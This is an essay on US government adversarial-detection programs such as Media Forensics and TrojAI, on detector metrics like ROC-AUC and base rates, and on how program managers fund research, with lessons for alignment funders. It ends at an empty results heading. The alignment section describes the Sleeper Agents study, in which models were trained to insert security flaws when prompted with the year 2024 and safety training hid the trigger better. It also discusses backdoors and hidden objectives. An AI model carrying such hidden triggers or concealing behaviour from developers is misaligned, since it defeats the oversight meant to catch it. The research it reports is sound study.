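# What US government adversarial-detection programs teach public funders of AI alignment research

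## What the programs were and what makes detection adversarial

Adversarial detection is the work of finding something that another party is trying to hide, such as a doctored photograph, an intruder on a computer network or a secret behavior inside an AI model. Two US government research agencies have paid universities and companies to get better at it. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) has done so since the late 1990s. The government set up the other, the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), in 2007. Their programs are relevant to AI alignment research, a newer field that governments have begun to fund, because it also has to deal with concealment. An AI system can behave well in its developers' tests and badly elsewhere.

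### The two agencies

DARPA's *The Sputnik surprise* recounts that Secretary of Defense Neil McElroy issued the directive establishing the agency on February 7, 1958. The Soviet Union had launched the satellite Sputnik four months earlier, and DARPA's stated mission is still to "create and prevent technological surprise". The agency is part of the Defense Department and had a budget of $4.322 billion for fiscal year 2026. Much of that money goes to performers, the universities, companies and laboratories that carry out a program's research. In 2016 DARPA had about 220 government employees. Nearly 100 of them were program managers, who serve three to five years, design the programs and choose the teams. Together they oversaw about 250 programs. The office behind two of the programs below, long known as the Information Innovation Office, became the Information Processing Techniques Office in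 May 2026.

IARPA is the intelligence agencies' version of the same idea. The government conceived it in 2006 and set it up in 2007 under the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, according to Trajectory Magazine's *Quantum Leaps*. IARPA hands its research results to the intelligence agencies to put to use and does not field technology itself, according to its *Our Mission*. In an older statement, IARPA said that no program starts without both a powerful research idea and an exceptional person to manage it. It also said that it accepts failure in high-risk research if the team worked with integrity and fully documented the results. The agency still funds work on concealment. *IARPA Unveils Five AI-Focused Research Programs to Advance Intelligence Capabilities* (Smith, 2026) lists DECIPHER, a program meant to detect and interpret coded language.

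### Six programs

DARPA's Media Forensics program (MediFor) dealt with doctored images and video. In 2008 Iran released a photograph of a missile test, and American newspapers ran it on their front pages before anyone had established that it was a Photoshop hoax, according to Route Fifty's *DARPA wants better detection of doctored images* (2015). Analysts who checked such pictures had few tools and relied on their own experience. DARPA's *Media Forensics* says the playing field "currently favors the manipulator", and the program aimed to level it with software that assesses an image or video automatically. A successor, Semantic Forensics (SemaFor), analyzed whole news items, with text, pictures and video together. It also tried to determine where a falsified item came from and whether its maker meant harm.

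Two contests dealt with software flaws. For the Cyber Grand Challenge, DARPA invited teams to build cyber reasoning systems, programs that find and repair flaws in other programs without human help. More than 100 teams entered, and seven met in a final in Las Vegas that lasted nearly twelve hours. According to DARPA's *CGC*, each system had to protect its own machines and look for weaknesses in its opponents' while keeping the software working. The AI Cyber Challenge revived the format seven years later, when teams could build on large language models. Software flaws fit the pattern of hiding a little loosely, since most real bugs are accidents and the opponent is whoever finds one first and keeps it secret.

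The remaining programs concerned attacks on AI models themselves. IARPA's Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) looked for trojans, or backdoors, which are behaviors that someone has trained into a model and that appear only when a particular trigger is present. IARPA's *TrojAI* gives the example of a model that distinguishes soldiers from civilians by their fatigues, but that an attacker has trained to classify anyone wearing a certain military patch as a civilian. DARPA's Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception (GARD) dealt with inputs that an attacker has altered to fool an otherwise sound model. DARPA (2019) introduced the program with the example of a stop sign visually altered so that a self-driving car's software read it as a 45 mph speed limit. GARD aimed more at resisting such attacks than at detecting them, but it is included here because its researchers had to solve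 the same testing problem.

| Program | Dates | What to find | Who tested | Form of funding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Media Forensics (DARPA) | Announced 2015; now complete | Doctored images and video | National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) | Awards to research teams, including grants |
| Semantic Forensics (DARPA) | Teams named March 2021; in final phase March 2024 | Falsified news items and other media, their source and intent | PAR Government Systems | Awards to research teams |
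| Cyber Grand Challenge (DARPA) | Final August 4, 2016 | Flaws in custom-made software | DARPA, in a live contest | Prizes of $2 million, $1 million and $750,000 |
| AI Cyber Challenge (DARPA) | 2023 to 2025 | Flaws in open-source software | DARPA, in a contest | Mainly prizes |
| TrojAI (IARPA) | Announced 2019; ran from 2020, with last test rounds in late 2024 | Trojans in finished AI models | NIST, Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory, Software Engineering Institute, Sandia National Laboratories | Awards to four lead performers after an open call |
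| GARD (DARPA) | Announced 2019; one lead team's award ran four years | Inputs altered to fool a model | Two Six Technologies, IBM, MITRE, University of Chicago and Google Research built the testing tools | Contracts, cooperative agreements, grants or other transactions |

"Other transactions" are agreements outside the government's ordinary procurement rules. For a sense of scale, one of the several teams in Media Forensics, led by Purdue, had a four-year grant of $4.4 million.

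In most of these programs, one group built the detectors and another graded them. In Media Forensics, NIST defined the tasks, generated the test sets, chose the metrics, wrote the scoring software and compiled the final report (Fiscus, Guan and colleagues, 2019, *2018 MediFor Challenge*). Evaluation required this much work in addition to the research because adversarial detection differs from ordinary detection.

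### How hiding changes the problem

A developer of software that sorts photographs of birds by species can set aside a tenth of the labeled pictures, measure accuracy on those, and expect about the same accuracy in use. Pictures of birds are plentiful, and an ornithologist can label them. Birds also don't change their plumage in response to the software, so next year's sparrows will look like this year's.

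Little of this holds when someone is trying to avoid detection, because a forger who learns what a detector looks for can change it. Many media detectors rely on statistical fingerprints, the traces that editing or generating software leaves in a file. DARPA's *SemaFor* acknowledges that a forger with a little more data, computing power or programming effort can often fool them. The program therefore looked for mistakes of meaning, such as mismatched earrings on a generated face. This gives the defender an advantage, because the forger must get every detail right and the defender needs to find only one or a few errors. The advantage lasts only as long as generators keep making such errors, and their developers have strong commercial reasons to fix them. GARD started from a similar weakness in existing defenses, which DARPA's *Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception* says tended to work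 only against particular attacks. A detector's measured accuracy holds only for a given opponent at a given time, and it can fall even if the detector stays the same.

Adversaries don't supply labeled samples of their work, so detection programs have to make their own test cases. In DARPA's Semantic Forensics program, teams led by New York University, NVIDIA and others were assigned to study the threat and devise challenge problems based on what an adversary might do (DARPA, 2021). TrojAI's testers built 19,264 AI models, roughly half of them containing trojans, according to the *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026).

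A great advantage of manufacturing test cases is that the testers know the ground truth, the correct answer for each case. But planting a trojan can also leave traces that make it easier to detect. In one TrojAI round, the testers used fixed phrases as triggers, including "mercury laboratory thermometer". A language model that had seen this odd phrase repeatedly in training would supply "laboratory thermometer" as soon as it saw "mercury", which made the trojan very easy to spot, so the testers had to devise a subtler method. If they hadn't noticed, a detector could have scored well by learning the testers' habits, and its score would have been weak evidence that it could catch an attacker with different habits.

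Real cases are rare or unlabeled. IARPA points out that a trojan's trigger has to be rare in normal use, or users would grow suspicious. Known cases are also a skewed sample, because they are the ones where the hiding failed. Iran's missile photograph is recorded as fake because somebody caught it. A better forgery from the same year would still be archived as genuine, and software trained on that archive would learn to classify it as genuine.

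Even a positive case is sometimes hard to define. A network that consistently misreads one category of input may contain a trojan, or its developers may have trained it badly, and the two can look much alike from outside. Reese and colleagues report that false alarms of this sort were a major issue throughout TrojAI.

### Measuring a detector

Two rates describe how a detector performs. The true positive rate is the share of target cases, such as doctored images, that it flags. The false positive rate is the share of other cases, such as genuine images, that it flags. Most detectors produce a score, and the user picks a threshold above which a score counts as an alarm. Lowering the threshold flags more doctored images but also more genuine ones, so both rates rise.

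The ROC (receiver operating characteristic) curve plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate at every possible threshold. The area under it, ROC-AUC, summarizes the curve in one number, the chance that the detector gives a random positive case a higher score than a random negative one, with ties counting half. Suppose two doctored images score 0.9 and 0.4, and two genuine ones score 0.5 and 0.1. The doctored image scores higher in three of the four possible doctored-genuine pairs, so the ROC-AUC is 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.0.

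The choice of metric changes what researchers work on. TrojAI at first ranked its teams by cross entropy, which treats a detector's output as a probability and heavily penalizes confident mistakes. For a clean model, the penalty is −ln(1 − *p*), where *p* is the detector's reported probability of a trojan. The penalty is about 2.3 when *p* is 0.9 and about 4.6 when *p* is 0.99, and it grows without limit as *p* approaches 1. According to Reese and colleagues, teams spent significant time adjusting their probabilities and learned to clip the extreme ones, which improved the score without finding any more trojans. The program eventually made its main metric ROC-AUC, which depends only on the order of the scores and so isn't improved by clipping of that kind.

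ROC-AUC does not account for how rare the target is, however, so a detector can score well and still produce mostly false alarms. If 1 in 1,000 of a set of 1,000,000 images is doctored, a detector with a true positive rate of 90 percent and a false positive rate of 5 percent will catch 900 of the 1,000 doctored images and wrongly flag 49,950 of the 999,000 genuine ones. Under 2 percent of its 50,850 alarms will be correct.

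This is the base-rate problem, the base rate being the share of positive cases in the whole pile. If π stands for the base rate, the share of alarms that are right is

TPR × π / (TPR × π + FPR × (1 − π)),

where TPR and FPR are the true and false positive rates. Put the same detector to work on a test set in which half the images are doctored, and about 95 percent of its alarms are right. Its ROC-AUC, if it gives only yes-or-no answers, is 0.925 in both settings, because both rates are shares within a class and take no account of how large the classes are. A test set with equal numbers of positive and negative cases is a sensible way to compare detectors. It tells a future user almost nothing about how many false alarms to expect.

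Catching more forgeries would barely raise the share of correct alarms, which in the example stays just under 2 percent even with a true positive rate of 100 percent. For half of the alarms to be right, the false positive rate would have to fall from 5 percent to about 0.09 percent. Verifying a rate that low takes thousands of innocent cases, which is one reason this kind of testing is expensive.

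The detector is still useful, because it cuts a million images to about 51,000 and keeps nine tenths of the forgeries. If a second detector had the same rates and made its mistakes independently of the first, running it on those 51,000 images would leave about 3,300, of which 810, or about a quarter, would be forgeries. Assuming independence is optimistic, though, when the same forger can study both detectors.

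### Where alignment research involves detection

Alignment research is work on making AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend, and on checking whether they do. The checking involves several detection problems. One is finding hidden objectives, which are aims that a model has picked up in training and that ordinary tests do not reveal. Another is telling deception apart from honest mistakes when a model gives its users or developers a false account. Alignment research shares a third problem, detecting backdoors, with TrojAI.

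In TrojAI, an outside attacker hid the unwanted behavior. A hidden objective may involve no attacker, because the training process itself can produce it. *Sleeper Agents*, which Reese and colleagues discuss as related work, falls between the two cases. Its researchers deliberately trained language models to behave helpfully when the prompt indicated that the year was 2023 and to insert security flaws into code when it indicated 2024. Standard safety training failed to remove the behavior. Adversarial training, in which developers look for inputs that provoke bad behavior and train the model against it, sometimes taught the models to recognize their trigger more precisely, which hid the behavior better. Because the researchers planted the behavior, the study cannot show how often such behavior arises on its own, but it does show that a developer's attempts to remove it can help conceal it.

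Much alignment research is not detection. A good part of it develops training methods, such as reinforcement learning from human feedback, which uses people's judgments of a model's answers to train it further. This work aims to produce a better-behaved model, and judging an existing model is at most a step toward that. Theoretical work, for instance on what it would mean for a system to have a goal or to accept correction, has no positive and negative cases to sort, so a false positive rate has no meaning for it. Interpretability, the study of a model's internal workings, is partly detection. Looking inside a model for signs of a lie is a detection problem, with a base rate and false alarms, but studying how the same model does arithmetic is not.

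## How program managers choose, steer and end research

A DARPA program usually begins with the person who will run it. Candidates for a program manager's job come from universities, companies and the military, and the biggest part of the interview is a practice pitch for a program. Joshua Elliott, who managed programs at DARPA from 2017 to 2023, describes the process in Statecraft's *How to Run Good DARPA Programs*. He estimates that nine in ten new managers end up running a modified version of the idea they pitched or something else. Elliott arrived with a plan for AI in scientific modeling and also ended up running a program on AI that could coach a small team of people.

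### From pitch to contract

Managers often spend a year or more reading, visiting researchers and holding workshops before they choose a plan, as Piore, Colatat and Reynolds found in *NSF and DARPA as Models for Research Funding* (2015). Then they must persuade the agency's leadership to approve it. George Heilmeier, DARPA's director from 1975 to 1977, required every proposal to answer six questions, which Fuchs lists in *Rethinking the Role of the State in Technology Development*. They cover the limits of current practice, the state of the technology, what is new in the idea, how to measure success, what the milestones and "mid-term exams" are, and how the agency will know the work is progressing.

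If the leadership agrees, the manager gets a budget and issues a public call for proposals, which DARPA calls a Broad Agency Announcement. The call divides the work into technical areas. The three areas in Elliott's program on coaching were building the AI agents, studying the psychology of teams, and evaluation. He wanted a single team to handle evaluation, building a virtual test environment and designing all the experiments.

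The manager asks experts inside and outside government to review the proposals but doesn't have to follow their advice. Piore and colleagues write that the manager alone makes the choice. But in Elliott's account, the office's leadership signs off on the manager's list, so at least one other person can object.

### Steering and stopping the work

DARPA contracts include performance targets, which managers often set too high on purpose. According to Piore and colleagues, when a team misses a target, the first question is whether the target was right, and the manager may rewrite it. Managing this way requires frequent contact with the teams. Elliott told Statecraft that he held working-group calls five times a week, spent whole days at performers' sites, and gathered everyone every six months, sometimes as many as 200 people.

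Some programs have phases, with a go/no-go decision between them. Fuchs describes one on optical connections inside computer chips. In the first phase, which lasted nine months, teams had to build and demonstrate the devices. Hewlett-Packard, IBM, Sun Microsystems and a group at MIT led the teams in the second phase, which was planned for two years. These teams designed networks of the devices and had to set themselves milestones every six months. Only Sun led a team in the third phase, worth $44 million. Go/no-go reviews became common under Tony Tether, DARPA's director from 2001 to 2008. In the 1990s, managers had checked funded teams' progress against targets much less strictly.

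Managers can also redirect a program without ending it. Elliott had spent $10 million to $12 million over four years on software that used older language-processing methods to extract causal claims from text. When large language models arrived, he replaced most of it with a fine-tuned model, which worked as well or better on the first pass. He considers this a kind of technical failure because he hadn't anticipated the models. Under a fixed grant, though, the researchers might well have finished the obsolete system.

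The same power is a risk for researchers. MIT faculty told Piore and colleagues that they believed Tether had canceled contracts to meet budget cuts, for reasons unrelated to the work. A sudden cancellation can leave a doctoral student without funding in the middle of a thesis, so several faculty members had spread their funding across agencies. When a program manager's fixed term ends, a successor takes over any projects still running.

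### The ARPA model and where it fits

Other agencies have copied these arrangements, and Azoulay, Fuchs and colleagues (2018), in *Funding Breakthrough Research*, try to pin down what they have copied. They drew mostly on DARPA and on ARPA-E, the Department of Energy's version, which received its first funding in 2009. Their "ARPA model" has four elements:

- a flexible organization, with few layers of management and freedom from civil-service hiring rules
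- programs that managers design themselves
- managers' discretion over which projects to fund
- active management of those projects once they are under way

Azoulay and colleagues suspect that the elements depend on one another. For instance, a manager who bets on risky projects needs the power to stop the ones that fail. This is plausible, but they acknowledge that nobody has tested it.

They also propose three conditions for using the model. First, the field needs a mission with measurable goals. One ARPA-E program on energy storage required a projected cost of $100 per kilowatt-hour, whereas a large federal initiative's goal of "revolutionizing our understanding of the human brain" includes no comparable measure. Second, the technology should be early on its S-curve, where performance improves slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again as the possibilities run out. Basic research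 with no application in view is too early for the model, and refining an established product is too late. Third, something must be blocking good ideas from reaching use on their own. New energy technologies need a lot of capital and compete with incumbents from the first day, whereas a startup with a promising drug can usually sell it to a larger company.

Most of this literature comes from a small group of people. All four of these authors had worked on the National Academies' 2017 review of ARPA-E, two as committee members and two as consultants. *ARPA-E's Internal Operations* is part of that review.

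### What happened when managers overruled reviewers

Unlike DARPA, ARPA-E collects scores from outside reviewers on every full proposal, but its managers (called program directors) don't have to follow them. Goldstein and Kearney (2024), in *Uncertainty and Individual Discretion in Allocating Research Funds*, could therefore compare the proposals the managers chose with those that scored highest.

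Goldstein and Kearney obtained records of 1,216 proposals submitted to the agency's targeted programs between 2009 and 2015. Reviewers scored each proposal from 1 to 5 on impact, technical merit, qualifications and management plan, and a typical proposal had three reviews. The agency selected 31 percent. To measure discretion, Goldstein and Kearney ranked each program's proposals by mean score and set a cutoff based on the number the program had selected. A battery program, for example, selected 9 of 74 proposals, so its cutoff was the ninth-highest score. They called any selected proposal below the cutoff "promoted", since selecting strictly by score would have excluded it.

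Of the 165 completed projects examined, 55 percent were promoted. If the managers had ignored the reviewers' scores, about 69 percent would have been promoted, so the managers agreed with the reviewers to some extent. One additional point in a proposal's mean score raised its chance of selection by 19 percentage points, compared with 47 under a strict ranking.

Program managers were more likely to fund proposals that reviewers disagreed about. When two proposals in the same program had the same mean score, the one whose scores had a standard deviation one point larger was about 14 percentage points more likely to win funding. That result lost statistical significance when Goldstein and Kearney dropped proposals with fewer than three reviews. The evidence was stronger that a high score from at least one reviewer raised a proposal's chances and that a low score from another did little to hurt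 them. Managers also favored proposals that reviewers called "creative", even at equal scores. But "creative" was one of fifteen words tested and appeared in only 2 percent of reviews, so I expect that result is partly due to chance.

The promoted projects did about as well as the others on early signs of progress. The table gives the share of all 165 projects that produced each result, and the difference for promoted projects adjusted for program, type of organization and initial funding. The margins are roughly 95 percent intervals calculated from the published standard errors.

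| Result | All projects | Difference for promoted projects (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| At least one publication | 45% | −5.5 (± 15) |
| At least one patent application | 42% | +2.6 (± 23) |
| Market engagement, such as private funding | 32% | +3.1 (± 17) |
| Any of the three | 75% | +4.2 (± 14) |
| All three | 8% | −1.6 (± 15) |

None of these differences is statistically significant, but the estimates are imprecise. The data are consistent with promoted projects being anywhere from 20 percentage points less likely to 25 points more likely to lead to a patent application. When Goldstein and Kearney defined promotion by a proposal's lowest score instead of its mean, promoted projects were 14 points less likely to produce a patent application. With fifteen such comparisons, one result like this could easily be due to chance.

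The larger gap is that there is no record of what the rejected proposals would have achieved. Every promoted project took the place of a higher-scoring proposal, so the study can't show whether overruling the reviewers improved the portfolio. It is also correlational, since managers may have relied on information missing from the data, such as applicants' replies to their reviewers. And it ends within about six years of the first awards, while a change in the energy system takes decades. Kearney is also an investor with The Engine Ventures, a firm that supports some companies ARPA-E has funded, as the paper discloses on its title page.

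The National Academies reached similar conclusions and recommended that ARPA-E keep its managers' freedom. Goldstein and Kearney supplied the analysis as consultants, so the review does not independently confirm their findings. It adds that after selection, managers rated each project green, yellow or red every quarter, and that at least 45 percent of projects had a milestone added or deleted. Only 25 of 440 projects were terminated, almost all with a final rating of red. Some projects recovered after several red quarters in a row, which an automatic termination rule would have prevented.

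### Managers as brokers

Program managers can also shape research before there are proposals to choose from. Fuchs found this in interviews with about 50 managers, academics and industry researchers connected with DARPA's microelectronics office between 1992 and 2008. One manager recalled a UCLA professor who showed him a graph, with two data points, suggesting that adding germanium to silicon usefully changed its electrical properties. "Two dots don't make a program," the manager told him, and the professor faxed a third the next day. The manager sent him a little money, then called a researcher at IBM, learned that IBM had noticed the same effect, and funded IBM's work too, with about $2 million.

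At that stage the manager may have been the only person who knew what each group was doing. The manager hadn't yet introduced the groups to one another, so Fuchs points out that this isn't brokering in the usual sense. DARPA brought them together later by requiring the researchers it funded to present their work at shared workshops. Its money also served as an endorsement. One manager said DARPA's interest had persuaded IBM to spend its own funds, and a professor said it made a later grant from the National Science Foundation (NSF) easier to get.

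### Comparison with peer-reviewed grants

In ordinary peer review, researchers score proposals from their own discipline, and the agency funds the proposals in order of score until the money runs out. The NSF and the National Institutes of Health (NIH) both work roughly this way, but their staff have some discretion. Piore and colleagues found that NSF managers may fund a proposal out of order if they justify it in writing and a supervisor approves. NIH staff can ask for a special review of a low-scoring proposal, though they seldom do.

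Reviewers' scores predict a grant's results to some extent. The National Academies cite a study by Li and Agha in which NIH grants with scores one standard deviation worse produced 15 percent fewer citations and 14 percent fewer follow-on patents. Goldstein and Kearney cite a later analysis of the same data, in which Fang and colleagues found that scores predicted performance only among the very best-rated grants. Reviewers also seem to mark down novelty. In a randomized experiment by Boudreau and colleagues, evaluators gave systematically lower scores to highly novel proposals.

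The 22 MIT faculty members whom Piore and colleagues interviewed described much the same bias. Many said that the NSF cared so much about feasibility that applicants had to do much of the research before asking for money to do it. They found DARPA more stimulating and its awards larger, but said that its quarterly reports burdened basic research and that NSF money was safer. Nearly all had received DARPA funding, so the sample probably included few researchers whom DARPA had put off. One who had served on NSF panels argued that panels could pick risky work if the agency told them to. If he is right, some of the caution blamed on peer review comes from the agency's instructions to its panels.

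According to MIT's records, 12.9 percent of DARPA's awards to the university between 1997 and 2008 led to a patent, compared with 3.0 percent of the NSF's. But DARPA's awards were almost four times as large on average, and the NSF spent slightly less per patent, $6.5 million against $7.1 million. DARPA spent less per startup, $54.5 million against $83.6 million. The two agencies fund different kinds of work, so this rough comparison is weak evidence about the effects of program managers' discretion.

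A third way to fund research is to leave the choices to the researchers, which avoids the conservatism of review panels without requiring a powerful manager. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute funds "people, not projects", and Azoulay and colleagues cite evidence that its scientists published more high-impact papers than similar scientists on NIH grants.

### Objections to relying on one manager

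A program that relies on its manager's judgment risks being only as good as that manager. At ARPA-E, the share of projects that managers selected against the ranking ranged from about 30 percent in some programs to 91 percent in others. Elliott told Statecraft that he had taken on too many programs at once and had been slow to learn how much of the job was managing people, a skill DARPA paid little attention to in hiring. The National Academies also cite discouraging evidence from outside research funding, a study in which employees whom managers had hired despite low test scores left their jobs sooner than higher scorers did.

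Defenders of the model reply that there are checks on the manager. Leaders approve the program and the selections, and they review progress, usually every year. A manager can also fund competing approaches to one problem, which limits the damage from a single bad judgment. Accountability is weaker, since managers often leave before anyone knows how their projects turned out. Azoulay and colleagues suggest that reputation partly makes up for this, because a manager who does well can expect a better job afterward. Nobody seems to have measured how well any of these checks work.

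Short terms bring in new ideas, but they could also cause an agency to lose institutional knowledge. At DARPA, consulting firms provide much of the continuity. Piore and colleagues found that long-serving contractors, some of them former managers, trained new managers and advised them throughout their terms. They concluded that much of DARPA's flexibility is an illusion, because its permanent staff have in effect moved outside the agency. At ARPA-E, 70 percent of projects changed managers at least once, and the National Academies found no link between a change and early termination or a poor final rating. Projects that changed managers were more likely to file for a patent, but this may be only because extended projects had more time both to change managers and to file. The analysis adjusted for projects' planned length, not their actual length.

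Program managers may favor organizations they have ties to. In *DARPA's Role in Financing Innovation*, Ebrahimi, Musacchio and Nandy (2025) examined DARPA's payments from 2012 to 2019 and found that recipients where a program manager had previously worked or studied got about 28 percent more money a year. These recipients later produced more patents, and more-cited ones, even after adjustment for their earlier patents and DARPA funding. But they did no better on projects they had started before the connection existed. The researchers infer that managers know things about these organizations that the records don't show, and use that knowledge well.

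The paper is a preliminary draft, and it doesn't rule out the simpler explanation that money alone produced the extra patents. Connected recipients had more money, and the statistical model doesn't adjust for the size of the current award. The data also leave out applicants whom DARPA rejected, who would be the victims of any favoritism. ARPA-E handles conflicts of interest by giving the proposal to a different manager. This guards against favoritism, but if Ebrahimi and colleagues are right, it also loses some useful knowledge.

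DARPA's reputation rests heavily on successes that people picked out afterward, such as the internet. The most extensive evaluation that Piore and colleagues knew of covered projects with good records and left out those that DARPA had abandoned or folded into others. DARPA refused to give Piore and colleagues the data for a more systematic study. It also declines to estimate a success rate, saying that it redefines struggling projects more often than it ends them. The internet may make up for a great many failures, as DARPA's defenders usually argue, but it would do so even if DARPA had only been lucky once, so it gives no reason to credit the managers' discretion.

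Agencies could get better evidence by varying managers' terms, the frequency of reviews and the length of projects, and comparing the results, as Azoulay and colleagues suggest. An agency could also fund a few high-scoring proposals that its managers had rejected, which would supply the comparison missing from the ARPA-E study.

### When discretion helps

The ARPA-E evidence supports the claim that discretion gets money to proposals that divide reviewers, without a detectable loss in early results. Nobody has shown that discretion produces better research than peer review. ARPA-E's managers were technical experts on fixed terms. They had written outside reviews and about three full proposals for every one they could select. They checked each project quarterly and could change or end it. It is unknown whether discretion would work as well without these conditions.

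The case for a clear, measurable mission rests more on argument and experience than on data. Goldstein and Kearney caution that discretion may not suit an agency that lacks such a mission. Elliott cites HSARPA, the Department of Homeland Security's attempt at an ARPA, which he says soon collapsed. Former staff blamed much of the trouble on the lack of a clear mission, which left them no good way to decide which risks were worth taking.

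## Media Forensics: independent testing on hidden data

A program manager who can drop a team needs a measure of its work that the team can't influence. For Media Forensics (MediFor), DARPA got one by funding NIST to test the teams' software every year from 2017 to 2020. NIST called the first round the Nimble Challenge and the later ones the Media Forensics Challenge. The scores are now out of date because they come from detectors that are at least six years old and were never tested on today's image generators. The successor program, Semantic Forensics, and later work deal with those generators.

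### Who did what

*2020 MediFor Challenge Evaluation Overview* (Fiscus, Guan and colleagues, 2020) describes three groups of contractors besides NIST. Detector teams, at organizations such as Kitware, Purdue and the University of Maryland, wrote programs that each looked for specific traces of editing. One program might check whether light falls consistently on a face, and another whether the camera's sensor noise continues across the whole picture. Fusion teams worked on combining many detectors into one judgment of an image's integrity. PAR Government and five other organizations produced the doctored images and videos.

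The case for fusion was that the detectors had different weaknesses. After the first test, *MediFor Nimble Challenge Evaluation 2017* (Fiscus, Guan and colleagues, 2017) compared each system's ability to locate edits with that of an "oracle fusion", an ideal combination of them all. The oracle did much better than any single system, which suggested that the systems were failing on different images. This result is only an upper limit, because the oracle uses the right answers, while a real fusion program has to select the right detector without them.

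NIST split an investigator's job into separate tasks. *The 2017 Nimble Challenge Evaluation* (Fiscus, Guan and colleagues, 2017) illustrates this with a fictitious insurance claim. A Mr. Smith says that he crashed into a ditch because an excavating company had failed to protect its work site. The claim is supported by a forged photograph, in which someone has pasted in the car, added its shadow and hidden the fence behind a copy of a backhoe's arm. An investigator would want to know whether and where the photograph was altered, whether the original exists, and whether the picture fits the camera, date and place claimed for it.

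In the 2017 test, software had to detect and locate edits, decide whether part of one given image came from another, find related images in a pool of a million, and reconstruct how they derived from one another. In 2018 NIST added tests of whether an image came from a claimed camera or event.

### One image through the test

NIST's *Media Forensics Challenge 2019 Evaluation Plan* (2018) includes a typical test image. An editor removed a jogger from an ordinary photograph, duplicated a window and pasted in a hawk from another photograph.

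The editors logged their work as they went, because Fiscus and colleagues considered it nearly impossible to work out an image's editing history from the finished version. PAR Government had developed the logging program with NIST. The log, called a journal, is a graph in which each point is a version of the image and each link is an operation that turned one version into the next. For each operation, the journal records the type of edit, its purpose and a mask of the pixels it changed. In this case it would list the hawk as a splice, the window as a clone and the jogger as a removal.

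NIST then mixed the doctored images with genuine ones from known cameras and photographers. The software under test received each image file and a line of basic information, such as the image's dimensions. In the "image only" condition, it could use just the pixels, while in another it could also read the file's header, which can contain information about the camera and editing software. It had to process each image independently, and its developers had to finish all training and tuning beforehand.

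For each image, the software returned a confidence score between 0 and 1, with higher scores meaning the image was more likely doctored. It could also return a grayscale mask the size of the image, with darker pixels where an edit was more likely. A perfect mask for this image would have three dark patches, at the hawk, the extra window and the place where the jogger had been.

How well the test was hidden depended on who ran the software. In the open evaluation, teams ran it on their own computers and sent NIST the output, so they had the images but not the answers. In the sequestered evaluation, teams handed in working software, and the testers ran it on images the teams never received. Only the sequestered evaluation fully hid the data, and it took time to set up. In 2018 a contractor, Data Machines, showed that it could run teams' software in containers, which are packages holding a program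 and everything it needs to run. The testers used containers for the main image and video tasks in 2019 and for several more tasks in 2020. They also used containers because the fusion teams, which combined detectors, needed the detectors themselves to train their combinations.

Most of the scores below come from the less well hidden images. *2018 Media Forensics Challenges (MFC18)* (Lee, Yates and colleagues, 2020) reports only the open evaluation, and the 2020 scores also come from the open part of that year's images. The rules forbade teams to train on the test images, but NIST had to trust them to comply. Teams could also submit many versions. One team submitted 27 for image detection in 2018, and the paper reports the one that scored highest. Choosing the best of 27 after seeing the scores slightly inflates a team's result, even if everyone follows the rules.

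### Scoring detection and location

NIST's main measure of detection was ROC-AUC. NIST also reported the share of doctored images that a system caught at a 5 percent false positive rate. This second measure is closer to what someone screening many images cares about, because it shows how a detector performs when false alarms have to be fairly rare.

For location, NIST compared the software's mask with the true one, pixel by pixel. Simple accuracy would be a poor measure here. If the hawk covers 1 percent of a picture, a blank mask is 99 percent accurate and useless. NIST instead used the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC):

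MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

TP is the number of edited pixels that the software marked, and FN is the number it missed. FP is the number of untouched pixels that it marked, and TN is the number it left alone. A perfect mask scores 1, a mask unrelated to the truth scores about 0, and an exactly inverted mask scores −1. A blank mask makes the denominator zero, and NIST gives it a score of 0.

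The same formula applies to stretches of video. In an example from Fiscus and colleagues' 2020 slides, TP is 2, TN is 8, FP is 4 and FN is 2. The software classifies 10 of the 16 pieces correctly, but its MCC is only (16 − 8) / √(6 × 4 × 12 × 10), or about 0.15.

NIST's version of the measure was generous. Converting a gray-scale mask to a yes-or-no mask requires a cutoff, and NIST's scoring program tried every cutoff for each image and kept the one that scored best. A real user, who doesn't have the true mask, couldn't do this. NIST also excluded a narrow band around the edge of each edit from scoring.

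Because the journals recorded every edit, NIST could also score a system on one type of edit at a time, which it called "selective scoring." To test crop detection, for example, it kept all the genuine images but only those doctored images that contained a crop. In 2017 one system had a ROC-AUC of 0.58 on all the images, and another reached 0.86 on crops. Fiscus and colleagues acknowledge that an image with a crop usually contains other edits too, and that the system may have detected one of those instead.

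### The option to decline

Some detectors work only on certain images. A program that checks the lighting on faces, for example, cannot assess a picture of an empty street. NIST therefore let a system skip an image, provided the decision used only the image and its metadata. Skipped images received a confidence score of 0. NIST then reported the system's score on all images, its score on the images it had not skipped, and its response rate, the share of images it had not skipped.

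A detector that declines to answer on some images can have a much higher ROC-AUC on the rest without catching any more forgeries. Suppose a detector gives four doctored images scores of 0.9, 0.8, 0.3 and 0.2, and four genuine ones scores of 0.6, 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1. The doctored image scores higher in 10 of the 16 possible pairs of a doctored and a genuine image, so the ROC-AUC is 0.625.

Now suppose the detector declines the two doctored images that scored 0.3 and 0.2 and the two genuine ones that scored 0.6 and 0.5. The doctored image scores higher in all four remaining pairs, so the ROC-AUC on answered images is 1.0, with a response rate of 50 percent. The ROC-AUC on all eight images is still 0.625 when the declined ones are set to 0 and ties count half.

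Something like this happened in 2017 with a Binghamton University system that looked for the sensor noise that identifies a particular camera. It answered only 8 percent of the images. Its ROC-AUC was 0.85 on those images but 0.51 on the full set, barely better than guessing, which suggests that the method worked where it applied but was of little use alone. Declining images didn't always raise a system's score. Another system scored 0.52 on all images but 0.44 on the ones it answered, so it was poor at selecting which images to decline.

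Scores on answered images also can't rank teams fairly, because each team in effect chooses its own test. In 2020 a Kitware system scored 0.95 on images that had gone through social-media processing, but it answered only 27 percent of the trials. A competitor that answered all of them would have faced a harder test. The option to skip images still made sense for a program that planned to combine detectors, because a specialized detector is more useful to a fusion system if it skips the images it can't judge reliably.

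### Results from 2017 to 2020

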